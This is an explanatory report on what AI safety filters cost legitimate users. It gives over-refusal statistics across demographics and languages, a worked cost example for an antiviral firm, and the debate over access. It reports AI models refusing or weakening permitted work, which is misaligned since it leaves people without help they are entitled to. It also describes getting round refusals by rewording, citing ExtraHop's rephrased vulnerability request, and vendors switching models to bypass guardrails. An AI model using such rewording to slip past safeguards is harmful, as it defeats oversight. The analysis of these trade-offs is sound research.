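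Some gaps in refusal rates persist in newer models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that in two Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's stated ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 18 percent of all prompts with biographies, but 72 percent of those about abortion. Refusal rates can also vary with the people a prompt mentions. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 percent that mentioned Latinos.

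Dialect can reduce refusals. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open-weight models the same tasks with different introductions. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, but writing the instructions in African American or Singaporean English brought refusals close to zero. The researchers wrote the dialect themselves and used it only in the instruction, so real speakers might get different results.

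A low refusal rate can also be a bad sign, because a filter that works poorly in a language may let harmful requests through. The model was right not to refuse neutral prompts in Swahili, but that doesn't show it would recognize a dangerous one. Sabadin and colleagues found that when researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can be the one where it seems fairest. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless ones.

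People who write in languages other than English get too many refusals. In *IndicSafe* (2026), an older Mistral model refused 62 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that specialized safety models both refuse unnecessarily and miss harm in African languages.

Refusal rates also leave out answers that are merely worse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured these by comparing four open-weight models with versions whose safety training had been largely disabled. Both versions received harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and an AI judge picked the more helpful answer. For most of the models, the safety-trained version lost more often in other languages than in English. On two of the three prompt sets, refusals explained little of this difference; the safety-trained models answered but left out detail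 or practical steps.

Qwen3 was the exception, losing less helpfulness in other languages than in English. In a controlled version of the experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model, identical except that only one was trained on English safety data. The safety-trained copy lost 58 percent of the comparisons in English and an average of 42 percent in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's smaller loss in other languages to safety training that often doesn't take effect in them, so people using those languages keep more help but get less protection.

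None of these studies tested the biology and cybersecurity filters that block the most professional work. If a chemist at the antiviral firm writes in Malay, the biology filter could be stricter or looser than in English, and outsiders have no good basis for guessing which.

### Where blocked users go

Several reports describe security professionals moving to less restricted models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some researchers are leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), an alliance of 15 security vendors has proposed a system design that lets customers switch AI models when a request fails.

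These reports don't give the share of users who have moved or their reasons for moving. GLM-5.2 climbed quickly in the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but it also costs less than its American rivals. Security firms have other reasons to use several models. TechTarget cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40 percent of the vulnerabilities.

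A developer could use its own records to measure fairly well how much blocking drives users away. Users whose requests score just above a filter's threshold should closely resemble users whose requests score just below it. If the first group uses the service 10 percent less than the second over the next month, the block is the likely cause. The method works only near the threshold, so it would miss virologists whose requests always score far above it.

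Some blocked users reword their requests and try again. The security company ExtraHop found that many models refused to investigate a known Windows flaw when its staff named the flaw. Most of the models complied when the staff instead described a server making connections "it has no business making." Rewording takes time and practice, and the provider may never learn that its filter blocked a legitimate request.

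Moving to an open-weight model has other drawbacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people can manipulate these models more easily. The original developer also can no longer see the traffic, including any real misuse. But running its own model benefited Hugging Face by keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems.

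### Putting a price on a block

The simplest method is to count hours. If a refusal during an attack sets four responders back three working days each, at $100 an hour, the employer loses $9,600. This leaves out whatever the attacker does in the meantime.

Cost estimates should separate delayed sales from canceled ones. If money is worth 10 percent a year, a two-month delay to a $1 million sale costs the seller about $17,000, while a cancellation costs the seller all the profit on the sale. Survey respondents who are asked only whether a delay hurt business could answer yes in either case.

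Analysts can also ask users what they would pay to remove a block, or infer the amount from what users do to gain access. Someone who buys a security key, subscribes and waits two days for approval must expect access to be worth at least the money and time spent. A user who refuses to send a passport may still value access highly but value privacy more. This method gives more weight to people with more money. A student who maintains free software may be able to pay much less than a bank, even if the student's patch would protect as many people.

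A developer could measure how much extra work a fallback model causes by giving experts the same task with an answer from either the blocked model or its replacement, hiding which model wrote it, and timing how long they take to finish. Yoon and colleagues' comparisons measure how often an answer is worse, but not how much extra work it causes. Only the developer can run this test on questions that its own filter blocks.

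The antiviral firm can serve as an example. All the numbers here are assumptions:

- Its five chemists send Fable 100 molecular-design questions a week, and the filter sends all of them to a weaker model.
- Compared with an answer from Fable, one in four fallback answers costs a chemist an extra hour.
- A rival model answers all the questions, and one in ten of its answers costs an extra hour. Moving to it costs $5,000 once.
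- The chemists work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, at $40 an hour, and the project can't go faster than they do.
- The firm expects a $5 million payment at the end of the project, and money is worth 10 percent a year.
- The drug has a 1 percent chance of reaching the market, where it would help 10,000 patients a year by an amount worth $10,000 each.

If the firm switches, its chemists lose 500 hours in the first year, which delays the project by two and a half weeks. If it stays, they lose 1,250 hours, and the delay is six and a quarter weeks.

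| Cost in the first year | Firm stays with the fallback | Firm switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists' time | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Moving to the rival | – | $5,000 |
| Delayed payment | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| Patients treated later | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $230,000 | $97,000 |

Switching removes more than half of the loss, and patients bear about half of what remains. Anthropic also loses the firm's subscriptions, but the table leaves them out because the rival gains them.

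The patients' share of the cost is the least certain. If the drug's chance of success were 0.1 percent, patients would lose about $5,000 after the switch, and at 5 percent they would lose $240,000. A firm deciding whether to switch would have little reason to count this loss.

### The dispute over concentrated losses

One side accepts that a few specialists will lose a great deal, because misuse could hurt everyone. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes a version of this argument. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches professional ethics. AI can give those abilities to people without that training.

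A filter's expected benefit can exceed the losses from blocking legitimate users. If 1,000 firms each caused $97,000 a year in losses like those in the example, the total would be $97 million a year. A filter that lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion biological attack by one percentage point would prevent an expected $100 million in damage a year, slightly more than those losses.

Schneier on Security's argument is a stronger case for restricting the general public than for restricting trained professionals, whom it considers fairly safe. Restrictions based on this argument are hardest on self-taught security researchers, who may have the skill and the ethics without belonging to a recognized profession.

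Others reply that blocking these specialists also harms the people who rely on the defenses and cures they provide. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage." Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to grow with autonomous agents, because attackers can pick an unrestricted model while many defenders have to follow their employers' rules.

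The effect of the filters on American models depends largely on how good the unrestricted models are. Talos says that unrestricted models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, the filters prevent less harm, but defenders who can switch also lose less. The remaining burden then falls mainly on organizations that lack the staff to run another model or whose rules forbid it. If the gap is still large, the filters prevent more harm but also hinder defenders more. Critics therefore can't consistently claim both that attackers lose nothing by using unrestricted models and that every defender who uses them loses a great deal.

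Critics have a stronger argument about visibility. A successful attack leads to news stories and hearings, but a vaccine that arrives a month late does not. Decision-makers therefore have more reason to fear missing an attacker than refusing a legitimate user. Hugging Face was an exception because its problem became public, and it soon got access.

Developers also avoid most of the cost of misuse, so this doesn't prove that they block too much. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a researcher $50 but costs the developer only $1 in lost business, and a successful attack costs the developer $1 million. Counting only its own costs, the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 1 million chance of leading to an attack. If the attack would cost society $10 million, the right threshold is 1 in 200,000, and the developer is too strict. If it would cost $1 billion, the right threshold is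 1 in 20 million, and the developer is too lenient.

Some people on both sides would rather vary access by user than set one threshold for everyone. OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that powerful tools should reach defenders broadly, with access that scales with "trust, validation, and safeguards." Hugging Face likewise says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Varying access reduces the conflict, but it shifts more of the remaining burden to people who can't prove who they are.

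### Shifting the burden back

Telling users why they were blocked is probably the easiest remedy. A banned user who knows which rule is at issue can send the right evidence. Detailed reasons would also help attackers, so a developer might name the rule without revealing what triggered it. Even that would have helped the user on OpenAI's forum, who learned only that the result was final.

Deadlines shift some of the burden of delay onto slow reviewers, if missing one has a consequence. In chip licensing, an agency that misses its deadline loses its chance to object. Automatic approval would be reckless for access to a model that can attack power grids. It would be safer to give applicants a lower level of access while they wait for a late review, or to publish how often reviews run late. Reviewers could still meet a deadline by refusing difficult cases, so deadlines work best when applicants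 can appeal.

Human review is more expensive but still affordable for a large developer. At 20 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in early 2026 would have taken about 130 people six months to review. Reviewers also need information that the filter lacked. In one study that Sabadin and colleagues review, people who were told the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A reviewer of biology requests could use proof of the sender's job in the same way.

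Compensating users for wrong blocks would give developers a direct reason to reduce them. As a small first step, developers could stop charging verified customers for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests to deter coordinated attacks, but that reason is weaker for a laboratory it has already vetted. Compensating users for their full losses would be riskier. A developer that owed the antiviral firm tens of thousands of dollars a year might stop serving small biology firms, as banks have dropped customers who cost too much to check. And if developers had to pay for wrong blocks but not for the harm from misuse, they would have reason to loosen their filters too far.

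None of these remedies compensates third parties. A patient whose treatment comes late, or a customer whose data a hacker copies during a delay, will almost never know that a filter contributed.
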